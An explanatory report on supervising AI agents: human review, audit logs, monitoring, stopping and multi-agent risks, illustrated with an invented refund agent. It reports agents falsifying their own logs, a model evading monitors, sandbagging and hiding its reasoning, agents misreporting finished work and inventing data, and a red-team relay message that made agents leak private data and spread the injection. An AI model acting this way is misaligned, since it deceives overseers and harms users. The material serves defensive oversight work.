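Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents but have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

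People also don't always interrupt an agent because they caught a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how many errors people miss. Anthropic acknowledges that it also covers mostly programming, where people can test the result. Shifting to occasional monitoring may be less safe in work that is harder to check.

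Anthropic's data on customers who build their own agents suggest that people supervise complex work less closely. Claude classified the agents' tool calls and detected some human involvement in 87% of those for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected involvement that wasn't there.

High approval rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they may seem. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, an attentive reviewer would have approved the same share. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. Rejection rates are ambiguous in the same way as approval rates. Response times are better evidence, since a clerk who approves 200 refunds in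 ten minutes can't be reading them.

### How well people spot errors

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which people reviewed requests from an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or about 40%.

Permission policies that other participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval, even though writing rules ahead of time might help people avoid making decisions when tired. The difference was 25 percentage points among the first 94 participants in the analysis, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points. Only 16 of those participants had written policies, but the result was similar once the researchers recruited more people. The participants wrote these rules for themselves, so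 the result doesn't show that a tested company rule, such as the refund cap, would do as badly.

Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any warning. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

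A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The retailer therefore shouldn't judge an approval screen by whether clerks like it.

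These experiments were small, and their participants had less at stake than an employee who answers for a payment. But errors in real work are probably rarer, which makes them harder to stay alert for. The retailer could test its own clerks by adding known false claims to their queue and counting how many they approve, with the payment system set to block those claims.

### Review as a limit on output

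If every action needs approval, an agent can do no more than its reviewers can check:

maximum actions per week = reviewers × hours each × 60 / minutes per review

A clerk who spends 35 hours a week reviewing refunds, at two minutes each, can approve up to 1,050 a week. If a faster agent proposes more than that, the retailer must let a queue grow, shorten the reviews or leave some refunds unreviewed.

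All three happened at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

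The company reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume shows what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

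| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People wrote more commented reviews, but the increase was only about in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three a month, while approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Automated AI review expanded to compensate, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to a decision, after the researchers adjusted for size and author.

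He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company accepted roughly the same share of pull requests, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. A stable acceptance rate means little when reviewers have become less demanding. The share of changes that are reversed can fall because the total has grown, and developers may have used AI for safer changes. None of the measures would detect flaws that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be expensive to maintain. The study also can't show whether AI review catches the problems that people used to catch, or whether many of the earlier human reviews caught little. It covers only one company, which has unusually generous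 AI budgets.

Public software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably explain it. For pull requests from people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. These people's work was already reviewed less often than others' in early 2024, before such agents were in use, but the rate then was about 50%.

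### Reviewing the riskiest refunds

The invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, averaging $40 and never above $500. If a clerk spends two minutes on each request, reviewing all of them takes about 67 hours a week. At $25 an hour, that costs $1,667, slightly more than the $1,600 of wrong refunds the review is meant to prevent. Reviewing only the riskiest 10% takes about 7 hours and costs $167.

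The smaller review is useful only if the wrong refunds are in that 10%. Suppose the agent makes 40 wrong refunds a week, averaging $40, and clerks catch 60% of those they see. The 60% is the rate for people who decided case by case in the permission experiment, although their task was different.

| Review | Hours | Wrong refunds in the review | Caught | Missed | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
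| All 2,000 requests | 67 | 40 | 24 | 16 | $960 |
| Riskiest 10%, good ranking | 7 | 30 | 18 | 22 | $720 |
| Riskiest 10%, ranking no better than chance | 7 | 4 | About 2 | About 38 | $96 |
| Riskiest 10%, every wrong refund ranked as safe | 7 | 0 | 0 | 40 | $0 |

The small review saves three-quarters as much as the full review at a tenth of the cost when the ranking is good. If the ranking is poor, the small review costs more than it saves, and the retailer may also wrongly believe that it has the problem under control.

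A ranking that looks sensible can fail completely once fraudsters learn how it works. The retailer might rank requests by amount, since a mistake on a $500 claim costs the most. If fraudsters discover that claims under $60 go through unchecked, they will send many small ones, and clerks will spend their seven hours checking honest customers' claims for expensive furniture. An AI screener that ranks requests by their wording has a similar weakness, because fraudsters can learn to write like ordinary customers.

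To check the ranking, clerks can also review a random 100 of the 1,800 requests ranked as safe, which takes just over three hours a week. If the ranking is good, 10 of the 1,800 are wrong, and four weeks of samples should contain about two of them. If it is no better than chance, 36 are wrong, and the samples should contain about eight. Clerks need to check these requests more carefully than usual, because every error they miss makes the ranking seem better than it is.

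### Should an agent's record earn it more autonomy?

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) argue in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that companies should reduce human involvement in stages as an agent proves reliable. At first the agent only advises, and by the fourth stage it acts largely independently within written policies. They illustrate this approach with an agent that answers customer email, but they don't test the approach.

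The main argument for this approach is that reviewers have limited attention. A clerk who has approved a thousand routine lamp refunds without finding a fault could do more good by examining unusual claims. An agent's performance on real requests is also better evidence than the retailer's guess before release. Anthropic makes a related argument against laws requiring approval for every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

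The opposing argument is that an agent's success makes people careless. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as over-trusting a system because it has performed reliably in the past. If a company relaxes its approval requirements because of a good record, the remaining reviewers may also become less attentive, even though each of their decisions now matters more.

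An agent's approval record may overstate its reliability. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. Suppose clerks review 2,000 refunds proposed by an agent, 40 of which are mistakes. Alert clerks who catch 60% of the mistakes reject 24 refunds, so the agent appears to be wrong 1.2% of the time. Tired clerks who catch only 10% reject four, and the apparent error rate falls to 0.2%. A company that relies on approval counts to decide how much freedom to give the agent would then give it more, even though its work has not improved.

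A long record also provides little evidence about attackers who haven't tried yet, or about rare disasters such as the runaway, which the retailer could easily go a year without seeing.

These objections are strongest against a record that consists of approvals, and against using any record to justify risks the company couldn't absorb. They are much weaker for small refunds if careful checks of random samples show few errors and the payment cap limits the loss. The retailer can reasonably give the agent more freedom there based on its record, one type of claim at a time, and start a new record when the model changes. Replies that don't use standard wording should still need a clerk's approval, however good the agent's record, because they could disclose an address and the retailer couldn't undo that.

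## Recording, monitoring, stopping and undoing

A retailer needs a reliable account of what an agent did before it can review samples of the agent's work or give the agent more freedom for performing well. An audit log is a protected record of what an agent read, decided and did that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct its actions.

### What to record

A log has to cover the agent's inputs, every tool call with its parameters, the results, and the authority for each action. A draft from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, lists seven minimum items:

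- the agent's verified identity
- whom it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and a number linking related entries
- the agent's security or risk status
- any later repair or withdrawal of access

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that this list leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. An entry could satisfy the list by recording "refund requested, allowed" without the amount or the card.

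The invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, averaging $40 and never above $500 each. A complete entry for one broken lamp might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry and request | Entry 48,211, request 20,931 |
| Time | November 10, 2026, 14:02:17 UTC |
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2, with the exact versions of the model, instructions and refund policy |
| Acting for | Head of customer service |
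| Inputs | Fingerprint of the customer's email; order 1182; delivery record; no earlier refund |
| Model's output | Item: lamp. Reason: broken |
| Tool and parameters | Payment system: refund the lamp on order 1182, $40.00, to the original card |
| Authorisation | Token 7730, valid for order 1182 up to $40 until 14:15; accepted |
| Result | Paid, payment reference 55102; 24-hour total now $11,320 |
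| Security status | No open alerts; access unchanged |
| Chain | Fingerprint of entry 48,210; fingerprint of this entry |

The fingerprints, or hashes, are short strings that no longer match the data if anyone alters it. The reply to the customer gets its own entry under the same request number. The payment system should also record each attempt before it pays, because otherwise a crash just after the payment could leave it out of the log.

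If a person approved the action, the log should tie the approval to the action's exact details. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the click doesn't prove that the user approved that email. An entry of "approved by clerk" beside a $400 refund could likewise mean that the clerk saw a request for $40.

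### Protecting the log

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete log entries before it is carried out. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified parts of their own records.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry contains a running number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous hash. If someone changes $400 to $40 in entry 500, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But a person who controls the whole database can recalculate every later hash or delete the newest entries. The retailer should therefore regularly send the latest hash to storage that its administrators can't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026)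 notes that outsiders must still trust an organisation that runs its own log.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

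Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model requested several actions at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

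Reading the record more carefully helps only a little. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, the best AI reader detected about half of the changes with few false alarms. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37%.

A second record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between harness and model, along with the programs the harness ran, in a place the harness couldn't write to. Software compared the two records in both directions. In one set of tests, with the rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and records of longer tasks may be harder to compare. An attacker who knew the rules got past them by reusing genuine sentences, until the researchers added a line of code to prevent it.

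The retailer's payment and mail systems already keep their own records, which can be compared with the log. Every night, software can check payments against the log. A payment missing from the log means the log is incomplete, while a log entry for a payment that the payment system has no record of may mean that the agent told a customer about money that never arrived.

### What the log itself exposes

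A detailed log of the refund agent's work contains names, addresses and complaints from thousands of customers. A thief who can't get into the order database may find the same information in the log, and an engineer investigating one payment could read everyone's email. The retailer should keep passwords and card numbers out of the log and let investigators open only the requests they need.

Privacy rules may require the retailer to delete a customer's email, but deleting log entries would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from fingerprints of the sensitive text instead of the text itself. The system can then erase the encrypted text after a set period without breaking the chain. After that, investigators can still see that the agent paid $40, but they can't read the complaint behind the payment. The retailer should therefore keep the text for at least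 as long as customers can dispute a refund. Fingerprints also give weak protection to short, guessable data. Someone with the fingerprint of a four-digit number can find the number by trying all 10,000 possibilities.

Logs also get large, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long reasoning and repetitive data can make important events hard to find. The retailer could keep a full record of every action and authorisation, but store only one copy of the standing instructions that every request repeats. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for those records.

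### Monitoring for drift

Monitoring means comparing what an agent is doing with what the company approved. Drift is a sudden or gradual departure from that approved behaviour. It can follow a model update, a new kind of customer request, or bad notes building up in the agent's memory.

The average refund is a useful measure for the retailer. Suppose refunds average $40 with a standard deviation of $60. The agent handles about 286 requests a day, so if nothing changed, the daily average would stay within about $7 (2 × 60/√286) of $40 on 19 days out of 20. An average of $55 would stand out on the first day. It would not trigger the $20,000 cap, because 286 refunds at $55 come to about $15,700.

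The retailer should compare each week's average with the approved baseline as well as with the previous week's. If the average starts at $40 and rises by $1 a week, no single week looks unusual, but after ten weeks it has reached $50. The owner can approve a new baseline if prices have gone up. The retailer should also track each type of claim separately, since a rise in one can hide a fall in another.

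The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's current goals against an approved specification before it acts. This is mainly useful for agents that set their own sub-goals. An agent assigned to find out why sales fell in March might decide to reorganise the sales database first. A monitor can stop the agent before it moves any data.

Corrupted memory is harder to spot, because each decision may follow sensibly from a false note. A company can test for it by running the same standard cases with and without the agent's notes. If the agent approves a claim when its notes say "all of Tuesday's parcels were lost", but rejects the same claim without the notes, the notes are a likely cause. Running each case several times helps to rule out ordinary variation. The company can then restore a copy of the memory saved before the bad note, and review the decisions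 the agent has made since that note.

A monitor shouldn't depend on the agent's account of its work, since agents have reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. The six agencies recommend several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs. For the retailer, the payment system holds the authoritative record of what the agent paid.

### How far to trust written reasoning

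Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it might catch a harmful plan before the agent carries it out, which a record of payments can't do.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

- The model has to write its reasoning down and need that text for complex work.
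- People have to be able to read it.
- It has to reflect the computation that produced the answer.
- The monitor has to recognise harmful behaviour in it.
- Reading it has to catch more than watching the agent's actions would.

A model's written reasoning can be readable and still mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, so researchers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The model may need the extra text to work out an answer even though the words don't describe the working. To test for this, researchers remove or alter parts of the reasoning and see whether performance drops. The model could also hide information in its choice of words, so researchers paraphrase the text and see whether the model can still do the task.

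Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less dependable in some leading models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

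These tests mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and says the results show a need for checks that don't rely on models' reasoning.

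Other developers report smaller or mixed changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic reported that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than Mythos Preview could. No developer publishes all five measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, and the developers' tests differ too much for close comparison.

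This kind of monitoring could weaken further if models reason in a form other than natural language. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning this way. OpenAI researchers criticised The Information's original report for causing undue alarm, and Davies and Bearman say the company has not categorically confirmed the design.

The retailer can use written reasoning as a warning but not as proof of good behaviour. If the agent writes that a claim looks false and then pays it, someone should stop the payment. Even if the reasoning looks innocent, the retailer still needs its other checks. Developers should be careful about penalising suspicious thoughts during training, because a model may learn to stop writing them down and carry on with the behaviour. Many deployers won't be able to read the full reasoning, because developers have an incentive to withhold text that competitors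 could use to train their own models.

### Slowing, pausing, isolating and ending

Shutting an agent down at the first alert could leave hundreds of customers waiting because of a false alarm, and might erase evidence held in its memory. A company can match the response to the problem:

| Response | For the refund agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | It pays one refund every ten minutes, and a queue builds up. | Claims are unusually frequent but look genuine. |
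| Pause | New refunds wait, and nothing else changes. | Clerks find several wrong payments. |
| Isolate | It loses access to payments, email and the network, but its machine stays on. | Someone may have hijacked it, and investigators want to examine its memory. |
| End | Its processes stop, and the identity provider cancels its registration. | It keeps acting after isolation, or the company no longer needs it. |

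A pause can also cover only some work. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of its Astra training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving safety research.

People are often too slow to be the only means of stopping an agent. An agent stuck in a loop, issuing one refund of up to $500 every second, can pay out $300,000 in ten minutes (600 × $500) if nothing caps its spending. Ten minutes would be a quick response for someone who has to notice an alert, work out what it means and find the right switch.

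| Protection | Most the agent can pay in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| A person stops it after ten minutes | $300,000 |
| The $20,000 daily cap | $20,000, reached in 40 seconds |
| An automatic stop after ten refunds within a minute | $5,000, reached in ten seconds |
| A limit of one refund every two minutes | $2,500 |

The automatic stop needs a person to restart it. If it resets itself after a minute, the agent can pay another $5,000 each time.

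The stop mechanism must also be outside the agent's control. A message telling the agent to stop is just more text for the model to interpret, and the agent may not read it until it finishes its current step. IMDA's case study of OpenClaw recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with. At the retailer, the payment system can refuse the agent's tokens and the network proxy can block its connections, whatever the model does.

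Ending the main process may leave other work running. The refund agent might already have queued 30 payments, and a more powerful agent could have started sub-agents or scheduled a task for midnight. The stop has to cover all of these. It also has to deal with half-finished jobs, such as a refund that has gone through without a reply to the customer. A clerk can use the log to find the missing steps and complete them.

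The agent should also pause automatically if its monitor or log stops working. This follows the six agencies' advice that systems should fail safely by default, and it prevents an attacker from switching off the monitor and then using the agent unmonitored. The retailer should practise stopping the agent on the live system at a quiet hour, and measure the time from the decision to stop until the last payment. The agent works all night, so someone with the authority to stop it has to be reachable even at 3 a.m.

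### Designing actions that can be reversed

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but doesn't repair what it has already done. The chances of repair depend on the action:

| What the agent did | What the retailer can do | What it may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or changed a file | Restore an earlier copy | Changes people made after that copy |
| Paid a wrong refund | Cancel it before the money leaves, or ask the customer to return it | Money from customers who refuse |
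| Emailed a customer's address to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it, and warn the customer | The customer's privacy |

Rollback means restoring a system to its state before the agent acted. It works well for an agent's own workspace but can do damage in a system that other people use. If the retailer restored its order database to noon to undo an afternoon of the agent's mistakes, it would also lose every order customers had placed since noon. Reversing only the agent's changes would be better, but this requires the log to contain the old value of everything the agent altered. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which group related actions so that software can reverse them together.

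Restoring an earlier version of the agent is a separate step that may prevent the next mistake but won't return any money.

Agent developers can make actions easier to reverse in several ways:

- Delay the final step. If refunds wait a day before the money leaves, the retailer can cancel everything the agent approved in the past 24 hours.
- Move files to a holding area instead of deleting them, and don't let the agent empty it.
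- Give each refund a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. If a confirmation gets lost, the agent can then safely try again.
- Put the steps that nobody can reverse last, after all the checks.
- Keep backups under a separate account. An agent that can delete both a database and its backups can remove the means of recovery.

These measures also make customers wait an extra day for their money, and some will write again to ask where it is, which gives the agent more work. No design can undo a disclosure, so the only real protection is to keep the agent from seeing or sending the information.

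### Responding to an incident

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prepare and test a procedure for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent. The procedure is also useful for ordinary malfunctions.

Suppose a model developer changes the retailer's model on a Friday evening. When an order has several items, the model now treats the most expensive one as the broken one. By Saturday the average refund has risen to $55, and the monitor sends an alert to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. The head of customer service sees it on Monday evening. By then the agent has handled 857 requests since the change. The retailer overpaid by an average of $75 on the 171 that involved several items, or about $12,800 in total. All these figures are invented.

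1. Contain the harm. The retailer pauses refunds and cancels any that haven't left yet. Clerks take over urgent claims.
2. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone restarts or repairs the agent, an engineer copies the logs, the settings, the queue and any memory. When OpenAI rebuilt a failed server in July, it wiped the messages that agents had been leaving for one another.
3. Notify the people affected. The retailer tells the model developer, whose other customers may have the same problem, and the customers who received the wrong refund. If personal data had leaked, it would also tell the people concerned and any regulator the law requires.
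4. Repair the damage. Because the log records the model version and the order, clerks can find the 171 affected requests and check them in 17 hours, at six minutes each. Checking all 857 would take 86 hours. They also need to correct the order records. Otherwise the payment system, which allows one refund per item, will reject a genuine claim if the expensive item later breaks.
5. Learn from the failure. The retailer adds the misread emails to its tests, sends alerts to someone on duty, and returns the agent to an earlier stage of release until it passes.

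Turning off a machine stops an attack quickly but may erase evidence in its memory, so isolating it is often better. If customers' data is still leaking and isolation doesn't work, the retailer should turn the machine off even if that erases evidence.

The retailer might reasonably let customers keep some of the money, since asking for it back takes staff time and loses goodwill. But it should still count every overpayment as a failure, or its measured error rate will be too low.

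### Retiring an agent

An agent that a company no longer uses can still do harm if its credentials and scheduled tasks remain active, so switching off its main program is not enough. Nobody watches it closely any more, and its owner may have moved to another job.

The retailer should first stop sending the agent new requests and let clerks finish the open ones. It can then cancel scheduled tasks, end any sub-agents, and withdraw every credential, including keys from outside companies such as the carrier. The register of agents is a good place to start looking for these, but the network and payment logs may show connections that nobody wrote down. The retailer also needs to delete the agent's memory and stored customer data once it has no reason to keep them, and shut down the cloud machines it was paying for to run the agent.

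For the next few months, the retailer should set an alert for any attempt to use the cancelled credentials. An attempt at midnight on the first of the month probably comes from a forgotten scheduled task, while one from an unfamiliar address may come from a thief with a copied key. Either attempt will fail, but the retailer should trace it in case the task or thief has another credential that still works.

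The audit log has to outlast the agent, since a customer might dispute a refund months later. Whoever closes the agent's accounts should check that they don't also delete the keys that decrypt the log.

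## Delegation among several agents

The retailer has so far run a single agent. In a multi-agent system, agents pass work or information to one another, and they can do so without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts two agents as linked if one can affect what the other does or knows, for example by editing a shared file. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through a server meant for software packages.

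Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government after consulting companies in insurance, finance and online retail. They found that companies rarely connect agents across departments on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent may start several others to work on parts of a job at the same time.

### What changes when agents hand over work

An agent can gain authority by delegating to another agent. Suppose the retailer adds a stock agent that can send out replacement goods. The refund agent can't ship a sofa itself, but it can ask the stock agent to. If the stock agent treats every request from inside the company as approved, the refund agent can in effect ship sofas too. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority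 of whoever sends an instruction.

Agents can also come to accept another agent's error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

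Adding an agent to criticise the others' work may not help much. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Agents that each behave correctly can still produce a bad result together. Suppose a customer reports that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The refund agent pays back $40, the stock agent sends a new lamp, and a complaints agent adds a $20 credit. Each followed its own rules, but the retailer has given away $100 in money and goods. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that some hazards appear only when agents run together, so single-agent tests can't predict them.

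The lamp example also shows why responsibility becomes hard to trace. An investigator would have to piece events together from three agents' records, and would then find that no agent had made a mistake. The fault lies in the rules, which did not prohibit giving a customer both a refund and a replacement.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate:

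- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

The lamp is a case of miscoordination, since all three agents work for the retailer. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a large collection of multi-agent failures, which Cemri and colleagues built by annotating more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly one in three multi-agent failures to miscoordination, including agents that withheld information or failed to ask for clarification.

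Agents can come into conflict without being hostile to each other. In the GovSim simulations, language models shared a resource, such as a fishery, that renewed itself if they left enough of it. Given neutral instructions, they quickly used it up in most rounds. A company's own agents could likewise use up a shared daily allowance of calls to an outside service, leaving none of them able to finish their tasks.

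The best real-world evidence on collusion comes from software simpler than language models. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. The algorithms could not communicate with each other, so a ban on messages between them would have had no effect. The sellers profited, so they had little reason to look for the problem.

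Hammond and colleagues add seven conditions that can lead to these failures:

- Agents hold private information.
- A small change in a network alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour.
- Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
- Agents can't make promises that others have reason to believe.
- A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
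- Connections between agents give attackers new openings.

Some failures don't fit well into a classification based on agents' goals. In AI Village, nobody wanted the contact list to be false, and the agents cooperated too readily in looking for it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that agents' incompetence or vulnerability sometimes matters more than their objectives.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

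The remedies depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by how much governance the agents have in common:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent. | The retailer's refund, stock and complaints agents | The retailer can change or stop any of them. |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules. | The retailer's purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. | Each company controls its own agents, and the marketplace enforces the rules between them. |
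| Open environment: no common authority exists. | A stranger's AI assistant emails the refund agent. | The retailer controls only its own side. |

A company can move into an open environment without deciding to. The retailer set up its mailbox for people, but a customer may use an AI assistant to write to it. Reid and colleagues warn that such a customer adds an agent that the company doesn't govern. For this setting, they recommend restricting what the company's own agent can do, among other measures. The retailer's form already does this, because an assistant's email can affect only the item and the reason.

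Agents from different companies can also interpret the same word differently. Two agents may both fill in a field marked "deadline", one with the date of dispatch and the other with the date of arrival. A shared format won't prevent this, so the companies have to agree on definitions as well.

Mistakes are harder to reverse once another company has acted on them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent had checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but this buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

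Each company's log also covers only its own systems. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants share a system for identifying agents and keep a joint log, with each company signing the record of what its own agents did. Signing commits a company to its account, which is useful if another company's records disagree, but it doesn't prove that an action took place.

The framework is most useful for showing a company where its control ends. It helps much less with choosing among safeguards, because Reid and colleagues say they don't prescribe any and describe those they list as measures that could in principle work.

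### Microsoft's attacks on a network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and became active every few minutes. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade and transfer money. The platform limited their tool use and made them wait 30 minutes between posts.

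In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message that looked like a relay game. The message contained instructions to fetch private data from the wallet of the agent's user, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of the recipient's choice. All six agents in the group followed them. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the victims' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

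In another test, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false warning about a second agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and more than a third came from the agent that had posted the warning. Some of the agents invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

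Checking a claim with others didn't reliably protect the agents either. The attacker used three accounts to contact agents about the same fictitious audit, and the accounts named one another as people who could confirm it. Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied. One disclosed whom it had been messaging and summarised the conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

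These tests show that such attacks can work, but they give little evidence of how often. The relay test involved one message and six agents, and some of the models were already old. Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt habits that limited how far attacks spread, though it describes defence as an open challenge. The clearest practical lesson comes from the action limits, which ended the relay without needing any agent to recognise the attack, but only after all six had given away private data.

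### Three checkers with the same blind spot

A company might have several agents check each decision. Suppose the retailer uses three checking agents, each of which misses 10% of wrong refunds, and stops a refund if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a wrong refund 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all miss the same 10%, the miss rate will be 10%, the same as with one checker.

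The hypothetical refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, which average $40 and never exceed $500. It makes 40 wrong refunds a week. Independent checkers would miss about two of these a year, while checkers with identical blind spots would miss four a week.

Most real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Let b be the share of wrong refunds that all the checkers are bound to miss, and q the chance that each one independently misses any other wrong refund:

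one checker's miss rate = b + (1 − b) × q

three checkers' miss rate = b + (1 − b) × q³

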